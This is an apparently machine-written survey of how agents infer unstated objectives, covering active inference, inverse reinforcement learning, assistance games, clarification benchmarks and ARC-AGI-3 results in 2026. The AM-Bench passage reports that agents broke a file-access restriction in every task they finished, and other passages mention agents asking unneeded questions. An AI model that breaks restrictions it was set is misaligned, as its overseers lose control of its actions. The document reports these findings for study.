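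Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent should prefer a goal whose telic states it can all reach through a series of small changes to its policy. If a state is too far from the agent's present behaviour, the agent adds an intermediate state between the two. This seems a useful way of making a goal manageable, but the procedure starts from the agent's current goal, so it doesn't explain where the first goal comes from. It also assumes that the agent prefers manageable goals, though perhaps that preference would suit almost any agent.

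Amir and colleagues propose that an agent's goals shape which differences it represents at all, which challenges the separation between knowing how the world works and wanting something in it. This is plausible for an agent already pursuing something. But they assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and set aside how it got one, so their theory does little to explain what rats learn in an empty maze.

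### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, avoids the word "reward" by describing what an agent wants as what it expects to observe. The agent prefers plans with a low "expected free energy". If it can see which state it is in, this is:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[\,Q(S \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(S)\,\big] - \text{expected information gain}$$

$Q(S \mid \pi)$ gives the probability of each state under plan $\pi$, and $P^*(S)$ is the preference distribution. The first term measures the mismatch between these two distributions, and the second term gives the agent a reason to explore.

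Suppose the agent in the T-maze has a preference distribution of 0.9 for R and 0.1 for L. The mismatch is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, for a plan certain to end in R, and ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30, for one certain to end in L. The agent turns right unless it expects to learn much more on the left.

Even with both preferences set to 0.5, the agent still has an objective, because it prefers not to settle on one arm. A turn that is certain to end in one particular arm has a mismatch of 0.69, while a slippery turn that ends in either arm at random has a mismatch of 0.

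Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution. Some treat the environment's reward as the observation the agent prefers. Torresan and colleagues compared four versions of an agent in a grid world, with strong or weak preferences for the goal and with or without preferences for intermediate steps. Agents with preferences for intermediate steps navigated best overall but learned less about how the environment worked.

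### Language models left without a task

Large language models follow no formula for curiosity or empowerment when they run, but their training has already shaped how they respond. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. Szeider told each model in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The model could save notes for later cycles and write to a human operator, who mostly just replied to its messages.

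In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. One OpenAI model designed an algorithm inspired by ant colonies and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In four other runs, the models experimented on themselves. A Gemini model predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes instead. In the remaining seven runs, the models mainly wrote philosophically about their own nature. No model asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session.

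The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects and all three with Claude Opus produced philosophy, while Grok's three runs each followed a different pattern. Three runs per model are too few to show that a model behaves consistently. The set-up was also not neutral, because the prompt described the model as designed for continuous exploration and the operator's replies sometimes changed the model's direction.

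Later work suggests that many models do very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, many of them small or older, folders of records from imaginary public services, such as a hospital's staffing plans. The prompt let the models choose what to do in 1,800 runs and asked for a summary in another 600. In the open-ended runs, the models read the records 96.9% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task only 18.7% of the time. In 80.3% of these runs, they ran out of turns or time without writing a file. When asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs, though they read the records first in only half.

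Waiting may have been a reasonable response to such a prompt. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the model stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. It may have assumed that somebody had an objective and had not yet shared it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), however, models often kept acting after the task text was replaced with "xxxx" partway through household, science and shopping tasks. Some did so after acknowledging that the task was missing. They could still see their earlier actions, which may have suggested how to continue.

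Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, observed much livelier behaviour. They left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each on separate copies of a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents climbed hills, built towers, set up bowling pins and tested how far they could throw things. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. The agents had no task or score, but a file described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped.

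The agents' time on the island helped them later, much as time in an empty maze helped rats. The researchers gave four tasks to the experienced agents and to 13 newcomers. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers, but built no taller towers. Their knowledge was in their written notes, since the models had not changed. When the researchers deleted every mention of one technique for making new blocks from an agent's notes, it built two towers instead of six. Another agent got better at building a tall tower after they deleted from its notes the false belief that it had to throw blocks into place.

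Cloos and colleagues contrast their agents with earlier curious machines, whose designers had defined progress through a signal such as prediction error. Nobody rewarded the newer agents during their 30 hours, but they were not free of their designers' objectives. A file described a curious character to them, and even the five agents that ran without it used a model trained on human writing, which is full of games, art and experiments. Szeider likewise thinks that the patterns in the 18 runs probably reflect training.

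Comparisons across environments support this view. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with 1,000 runs of the same ten models in a sandbox without records. The models that produced the most in one environment tended to produce the most in the other (rank correlation 0.79). However, the models tested the limits of their environment 60% less often when they had records to read.

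## How can an agent infer an objective that exists but was never told?

If somebody has an objective and hasn't mentioned it, an agent can look for evidence of what it is. It begins with a list of candidate objectives and a prior probability for each. When it observes something relevant, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here *g* is a candidate objective and *e* is the evidence. $P(e \mid g)$ is the probability of seeing that evidence if *g* were the objective.

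Suppose the T-maze is a level in a video game, and the level ends when the player has done the right thing. The agent has three guesses about what that is:

| Guess | Prior | After a win with the lamp on the right | After a win with the lamp on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the lamp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| Reach the right arm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Make two moves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

On the first level, the lamp is in the right arm. The agent goes forward and turns right, and the level ends. All three guesses predicted this, so the agent learns nothing about which is correct. On the second level, the lamp is on the left, and the agent wins by turning left, which rules out the right arm as the objective. The other two guesses predicted the win, so they keep their ratio of six to one, and their probabilities become 0.6/0.7 and 0.1/0.7.

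Another win at the lamp after two moves would fit both guesses. If the lamp is on the left again, the agent should turn right, because the level will then end only if two moves are enough. The test will probably add two moves, since the agent expects to have to walk across to the lamp afterwards. An agent that only wants to finish levels doesn't need this test, because going to the lamp works under both guesses.

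Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the guesses the agent has already listed. Another possible objective, reaching the end of either arm, would also have won both levels, but the agent never considered it. If that is the real objective, turning right will end the third level and leave the agent wrongly certain that it only has to make two moves. Walking to the junction and back to the start would be a better test, since it takes two moves without entering an arm.

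### Clues in the surroundings

The agent can sometimes learn about the objective before it moves, because the maze's layout can reflect what its designer wanted. Suppose designers who want players to go right put a lamp in the right arm half the time, and designers who want them to go left put one there a tenth of the time. If both objectives seemed equally likely at first, seeing a lamp in the right arm raises the probability that players are meant to go right from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Players need this kind of evidence in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions.

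Such clues can also mislead. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, notes that infants readily attribute goals to tools and to natural objects such as clouds. An agent with the same tendency would infer an objective for a maze that has none.

People also leave evidence of what they want in places they didn't design for the agent. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. People know not to knock it over without being told, because somebody must have built it and probably wouldn't have made the effort without caring about it.

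Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. The robot knows where Alice started and how the room works, and it sees the vase still intact. It therefore considers everything Alice could have done that would have left the room as it is now:

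$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

Here $s_0$ is the present state of the room, and *θ* represents how much Alice cares about each of its features, such as broken vases or carpets. The algorithm searches for the *θ* that makes the present state most probable. For example, if Alice didn't care about the vase, she might break it on half her trips, in which case the probability of it surviving five trips would be only 0.03. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she does.

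Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small grid worlds. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted:

| What the robot does | Vase in its path | Toy train in its path | Apples to harvest | Train that needs a battery | Vase far from Alice's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction only | no | no | no | no | no |
| Also avoids all changes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
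| Also avoids closing off options | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Also infers what Alice wants | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The apple test is closest to the problem of an unstated objective because the robot received no instruction. It saw three apple trees and a basket with two apples in it, inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and began picking more, which the other methods gave it no reason to do.

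In the battery test, one of Alice's two batteries was gone and her toy train was running, so the robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and, more strangely, that she disliked batteries. It still did the right thing, because both preferences were reasons to put the remaining battery in the train.

The last column shows where the method fails. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot inferred almost nothing and walked through it. This happened because the robot knew exactly where Alice had started. If it had considered every possible starting place, it would have included some routes that broke the vase.

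The researchers chose the features by hand and told the robot exactly how its world worked, which they describe as unrealistic. The follow-up paper *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* uses learned features to go beyond grid worlds.

### Watching somebody act

An agent that can watch Alice has more to go on than the room she left behind. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine a prior with the observed actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. This requires an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they usually take the best action and make more mistakes when little is at stake:

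$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action *a* in state *s* to somebody with objective *g*, and *β* measures how reliably that person chooses well. Suppose Alice stands at the junction and wants to be in either L or R. The arm she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If *β* is 2, she turns toward the arm she wants 88% of the time. If the two objectives seemed equally likely beforehand, one turn toward R raises the probability that she wants R to 0.88, and three raise it to about 0.998.

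The formula assumes that mistakes are random, so systematic mistakes lead to wrong inferences. If a rat kept turning into the right arm of a maze out of habit, for food it no longer wanted, an agent using the formula would infer that the rat wanted the food, and each further turn would make that wrong conclusion seem more certain.

Watching somebody can also reveal that the list of candidate objectives is too short. Uchiyama gives the example of an observer who sees someone post a letter but doesn't know that a postal service exists. No goal familiar to the observer explains why anyone would push paper through a slot in a box and walk away. The observer could copy the action without understanding it, or could guess that the box is connected to something hidden and start experimenting. Uchiyama calls the second response "theory of environment", and proposes that people use others' behaviour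 to judge how many undiscovered goals their surroundings offer.

The proposal comes from a short theoretical paper with no experiments, but it addresses a real weakness of Bayes' rule by suggesting when an agent should stop choosing among its existing guesses and look for new ones. The observer in the example also has to learn how the world works before it can tell what the other person wants.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

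Even perfect information about how Alice acts leaves many possible objectives. Ng and Russell, who formalized the problem in 2000, worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* which reward functions make a given policy the best one. The successor representation *M* makes the condition easy to write, because multiplying it by the list of rewards *r* gives the values under Alice's policy. Her policy is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to a more valuable next state:

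$$P_\pi M r \ge P_a M r \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under her policy, and $P_a$ those for always taking action *a*. In the T-maze, the only real choice is at the junction. If Alice turns right there, the condition implies only that R is worth at least as much to her as L. She may love R, dislike it slightly less than L, or not care about either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no observation can rule out the last possibility, because someone who values everything equally might do anything.

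Some reward functions look very different but are equivalent within the maze. Suppose one gives 1 for reaching R and 0 for everything else, while another gives 0.9 for reaching the junction, 0 for R and −1 for L. With a discount rate of 0.9, a run to the right is worth 0.9 under both functions, and a run to the left is worth 0 under both. An observer who recovered the second function might conclude that Alice likes junctions and fears the left arm.

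*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calculates exactly how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. It shows that imperfect behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour. If Alice always turns right, we learn only which arm she prefers. If she turns right 88% of the time and *β* is 2, we can also calculate how much more she values R, because the formula relates how often she makes mistakes to the difference in value between the arms.

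The ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to act well for Alice in the same maze. It can use either reward function, since turning right is best under both. In general, most of the kinds of evidence the paper covers are enough to find the best policy in the environment where the evidence came from.

The remaining ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the floor is slippery, so a right turn leads to R with probability 0.7 and to L otherwise. A reward of 1 for ending up in R after a right turn averages 0.7 per turn. A reward of 2.33 for ending up in L after a right turn has the same average, because 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.7. Alice's behavior on the slippery floor therefore can't show which reward she has. Once the floor is dry, a right turn always leads to R, so an agent with the second reward has no reason to turn right. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend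 on where an action leads, a reward learned in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment works differently.

Watching the same person in several environments helps for the same reason, because each one rules out different rewards. The lamp test in the T-maze is a specific case of this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, can resolve much of the ambiguity.

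### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

These results assume that we know how people turn their desires into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p(R)*, and has to work out both *R* and *p*.

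If Alice always turns right, she may want what is on the right and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want what is on the left and always choose the wrong way. Or she may want nothing and simply turn right. More observation won't show which explanation is correct, because any reward function can fit any behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, the process that turns a reward function into actions.

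Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the facts, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A sensible account of Alice has to describe both her desires and her biases, and a short program can calculate her policy from these. The policy is therefore hardly ever more complex than the sensible account, and may be much simpler, and the theory "Alice wants nothing and follows this policy" adds only a few symbols to it. The theory that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always plans backwards, is about as simple as the sensible account, since it needs only two extra minus signs.

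A program's length depends on the programming language, so somebody could devise a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that the problem remains in any reasonable language. The problem also matters in practice because, if an agent knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss.

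Yet people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people often agree about who is being irrational, and so must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. An agent could use the same assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than chance rules out an Alice who always plans backwards. The theorem therefore seems to be more a reason to state the assumptions behind goal inference openly than to give up on it.

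The assumptions still have to be fairly accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard models of behaviour ignore well-known facts about people, such as how they respond to risk and delay. An agent using such a model may infer that somebody who plans to save money but spends it on payday never wanted to save. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. They expect that nobody will ever eliminate such errors completely outside very narrow tasks.

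### Acting while still unsure

An agent has to act before it knows the objective for certain, even when somebody has written down a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence, assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta \cdot (\text{value, judged by } r^*, \text{ of what } \tilde{r} \text{ produces in training})}$$

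Suppose a designer writes a reward $\tilde{r}$ for reaching the lamp, and every training maze has food beside it. The same reward would have worked equally well in these mazes if the designer's real objective, $r^*$, were for the agent to find food. The agent therefore remains unsure which to look for, and this matters once a maze has the lamp on one side and the food on the other. An agent in which training has already fixed the lamp as a proxy goal goes to the lamp without this uncertainty.

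In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the designer forgot about lava because none of the training maps contained any. The written reward gave no useful information about lava, so an agent that planned cautiously went around it. But such caution can also keep an agent away from new things that are harmless or useful.

Assistance games also model the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. This shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither activity needs a reward of its own. Watching, asking and waiting are ordinary moves in the game, worth making if they lead to better help later.

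Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Alice wants something from the left arm and a 0.4 probability that she wants something from the right arm. Fetching the correct thing is worth 1 to her and fetching the wrong thing is worth 0. If the robot guesses the left arm, the average value is 0.6. If it asks first, the value is 1 minus a penalty for bothering her, so it should ask whenever the penalty is below 0.4. Once it is 95% sure, it should ask only if the penalty is below 0.05. But if fetching the wrong thing would do damage worth −10, guessing is worth only 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average, and the robot should still ask whenever the penalty is below 0.55.

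The robot is inclined to help Alice because its designer defined its reward as hers. Shah and colleagues likewise added the inferred preferences to the robot's reward themselves.

The games become harder when the people in them are realistic. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the human's best move depends on what the robot currently believes, so a helpful person may act partly to inform the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different aims, some of whom may do better by misleading it about what they want. Most early studies used about ten possible objectives or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰, too many to list.

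### Do language models ask?

Language models can ask about an objective in plain words. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, removed important details from tasks that models could usually complete, producing 285 incomplete versions. They then gave the models a tool to question a simulated user, which was another language model that knew the missing details.

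The table shows how often four models asked, and the percentage of incomplete tasks they solved at least once in three attempts without and with the tool:

| Model | Using online tools: asked | Solved, without → with | Repairing software: asked | Solved, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47 → 78 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42 → 74 | 81% | 69 → 91 |
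| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39 → 71 | 11% | 79 → 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44 → 65 | 0% | 73 → 72 |

Models clearly did better when they asked questions. But in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, it asked about things it didn't need to know. The models also took some account of how much a question would inconvenience the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described the user as sitting beside it waiting to help, but only 124 when the prompt described the user as a busy executive. Its gain from asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points on a measure of partial progress.

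The wording of an incomplete instruction can matter as much as what is missing. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause models more trouble than deleting it. Models often made a confident but wrong assumption about what the vague phrase meant, whereas they noticed a missing detail more easily.

The rates in the table can change from one test to another. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of the models on incomplete tasks from a simulated software company. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had earlier measured 87%, 79% and 32%, respectively, on tasks from the same simulated company. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in the later test, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when they could already have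 done much of it wrong.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that they asked for clarification much less often. It combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran them 20,160 times on 48 tasks. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal, and 12.5% with the goal missing. When the instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in only about one run in ten with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs with the fourth.

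Nobody answered these questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated that if every question had been fully answered, the success rate with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with complete instructions. In most of the remaining failures, the agent never asked a question.

When Huang and colleagues removed a restriction from the instructions, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the rule in every one they finished. This wasn't entirely the agents' fault, since they may have had no sign that a rule existed. But they also seldom asked questions when the instructions mentioned a restriction and left its scope unclear. Answers to the questions they did ask would have raised success only from 33.7% to 36.8%.

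Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. In one test, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which had learned when to ask, did so for 85.6% of the vague instructions. It correctly judged whether a question was needed for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Agents using other methods sometimes judged this much less accurately despite asking at a similar rate, so the rate of asking alone is a poor measure of whether an agent recognizes what it hasn't been told.

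## How well do current models find the objective of an unfamiliar game?

A player in an unfamiliar video game has nobody to ask about the objective and has to work it out from what happens on the screen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, measures how well AI models do this. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, one model had reached 100%.

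### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 games and explains how its designers made them. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and takes one action, which can be a key press, an undo or a click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The designers avoided numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They relied instead on the more basic knowledge that objects persist and collide, things fall, shapes can be symmetrical, and some objects pursue goals of their own. They also wanted the games to differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

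The prompt for the models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explains how to reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a model never receives its score. After each action, it receives only the new picture, as text, and the number of the level it is on.

Each game has at least six levels, and the first is deliberately easy so that players can learn how the game works without instructions. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels introduce new rules or combine old ones, and the designers checked that a million random moves did not win them.

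Twenty-five of the games are public and 110 are private. ARC Prize made the private games harder, with rules that overlap little with those of the public games. It uses 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test models that run on their developers' servers, and the other 55 for a competition.

### Counting moves

For each level that a model finishes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took, *a*, with the number a typical successful human player took, *h*:

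$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 0.25, or 25%. If the model needs 100, the formula gives 1%, but the official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so it would run out of moves at 50 and score zero. The lowest score for finishing a level is therefore about 4%.

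Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model can earn a little extra for beating the human baseline, up to a cap, but it must finish every level to score 100% on a game.

The square is meant to penalize trial and error. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a trial competition with a few early games. The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those to find a winning combination. A program like this can win a level without identifying the objective, but it usually wastes many moves.

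A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has found the objective, but a low score is hard to interpret. The player also has to learn what the keys do and plan a route, and the score doesn't show which of these tasks went wrong. A model that has found the objective but can't work out how to reach it scores zero, the same as a model that hasn't found it.

### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants attended 90-minute sessions, received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved, and could try each game only once. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of the people who tried it, usually ten, finished all its levels.

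This is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games. That statement does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts on each public game. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Of the 342 attempts listed, 145 (42%) were complete solutions. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

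ARC Prize has also made the human baseline in the formula easier to match. In April it switched from the second-best player on each level to the median of those who finished it, which raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The median excludes people who gave up before finishing the level, so a model that scores 100% has matched typical successful players and beaten the average tester by a wide margin.

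### From half a per cent to 100%

The table shows scores on the semi-private games in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. In the other, its developer's software also preserves its private reasoning between moves.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
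| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The three other models that ARC Prize tested at launch, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Claude Opus 5 was the first to do well in the standard set-up. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

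Five days later, OpenAI published an explanation for the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also deleted the oldest part. One picture has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

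According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a single set-up without special settings for each company makes comparisons fair. In September, however, it began to report both kinds of result. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the second set-up the "Provider Adapter".

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's best score as 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different set-ups.

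Memory accounted for only part of the improvement. When Sol kept its reasoning in OpenAI's own test, it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, far below Astra's results on the harder ones. In the standard set-up, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol.

The best-known November figures also come from runs with the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but does not specify the set-up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking in the same report with 81.2%, so its 97.72% must also come from a run with the adapter.

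The adapter column seems the better guide to whether models can find a hidden objective, because a model that forgets the reasons for each move is at a disadvantage that has little to do with inferring goals. The standard column also measures whether a model writes down what it will need later, which ARC Prize expects a truly general AI to do.

### How a wrong objective forms

The spring failures are more informative than the scores because the models wrote down what they thought they were doing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding tools compared each run with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

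The clearest case is the game ka59, which has two target outlines and two characters the player can switch between. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character, but its plan worked despite the mistake. The second level could be won only by matching shapes and pushing things into place. By then Opus had turned its theory into a rule, "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

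The rule contains a mistake about how the game works, which led to a mistake about the objective. If clicking fills targets, filling them by clicking looks like the objective. The win on the first level fitted both this theory and the true one, just as a first win beside the lamp in the T-maze fits several guesses. Opus treated the win as proof of the theory it already had. It could have considered other explanations for the win and tested them on the second level.

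Opus's score didn't reflect its misunderstanding. It earned 2.04% on ka59. The game has seven levels, so the first contributes 1/28 of the total, or 3.6%, and the score implies that the median successful player needed about 28 actions. Opus wasn't much slower. It earned less than a tenth as much, 0.15%, for a win it had understood in another game, ar25. There it correctly noticed by its fourth action that movements were mirrored, but it took roughly four times as many actions as people did to finish the first level.

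Many testers also found ka59 hard. Three of the ten never finished the first level, and two finished it but got stuck on the second, as Opus did. Another two failed on later levels. ARC Prize doesn't report what any of them thought the objective was.

In other games Opus learned what its actions did but not what the objective was. In cd82 it knew after six actions that one key rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never worked out that it should use them to copy the pattern in the top left corner. In cn04 it discovered that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it pursued the wrong objective, trying to make whole shapes overlap, and mistook changes in the top row for progress.

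While Opus stopped looking for other theories too early, GPT-5.5 kept looking after it had found a good one. In ka59 it correctly identified the two targets and the second character, but didn't commit to a plan. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect, then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis uses separate runs that asked for more explanation.

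ARC Prize blames some of the failures on such comparisons with familiar games. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout and wasted actions on things that would have made sense in Breakout. But successful players make comparisons too. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, and collected 144 successful runs by 64 people. They compared these with runs by language models, including 119 successful ones in which extra software helped the models remember or test their ideas. Comparisons with things outside the game appeared in 26% of the human runs and 22% of the successful model runs.

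The important thing seems to be whether a player drops a comparison that fails. One person playing bp35 thought an object was a pipe that would teleport the player, as in the Mario games, but gave up the idea after trying it and finding that it didn't work. Liu and colleagues found 15 false conclusions in people's reports and 593 in the models' records. People later corrected 11 of theirs (73%), and the models corrected 451 (76%). The totals don't show that models make more mistakes, because their records are probably more complete than what people say aloud. All these runs succeeded, so they can't show how often a false belief makes a run fail.

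Players sometimes guess the objective before any win confirms it. In the maze game tu93, one person identified the green endpoint as the goal before the fourteenth action and reached it after the twenty-third. Liu and colleagues counted how often players correctly recognized a rule of any kind before it first took effect. People did so in 4.0% of cases, while the successful models did so in 7.3% to 11.3%, depending on the model and its software.

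### Rules and plans in shorthand

By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing much more exact notes than these earlier models. ARC Prize describes them as a kind of algebraic shorthand that Astra made up during play. In the game s5i5, it recorded the current level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several moving parts. In separate entries, it wrote a plan to extend one part to length 3, shorten another to 2, then shorten the first to 1, and listed the coordinates of the button for each operation. In wa30, it noted the turn, its position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing.

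Opus's rule about clicking targets mixed up what an action does, what the player should achieve and what to do next. Astra kept the state of the game, the controls and the plan in separate entries, which should make it easier to see which entry is wrong when a move has an unexpected result. But ARC Prize's published examples don't include a statement of the win condition, so they show more about how Astra pursued an objective than about how it found one.

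In a further test, Astra could also write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one to predict the patrols and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus made no such check after its lucky win in ka59.

Exact rules also reduced the number of actions needed. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

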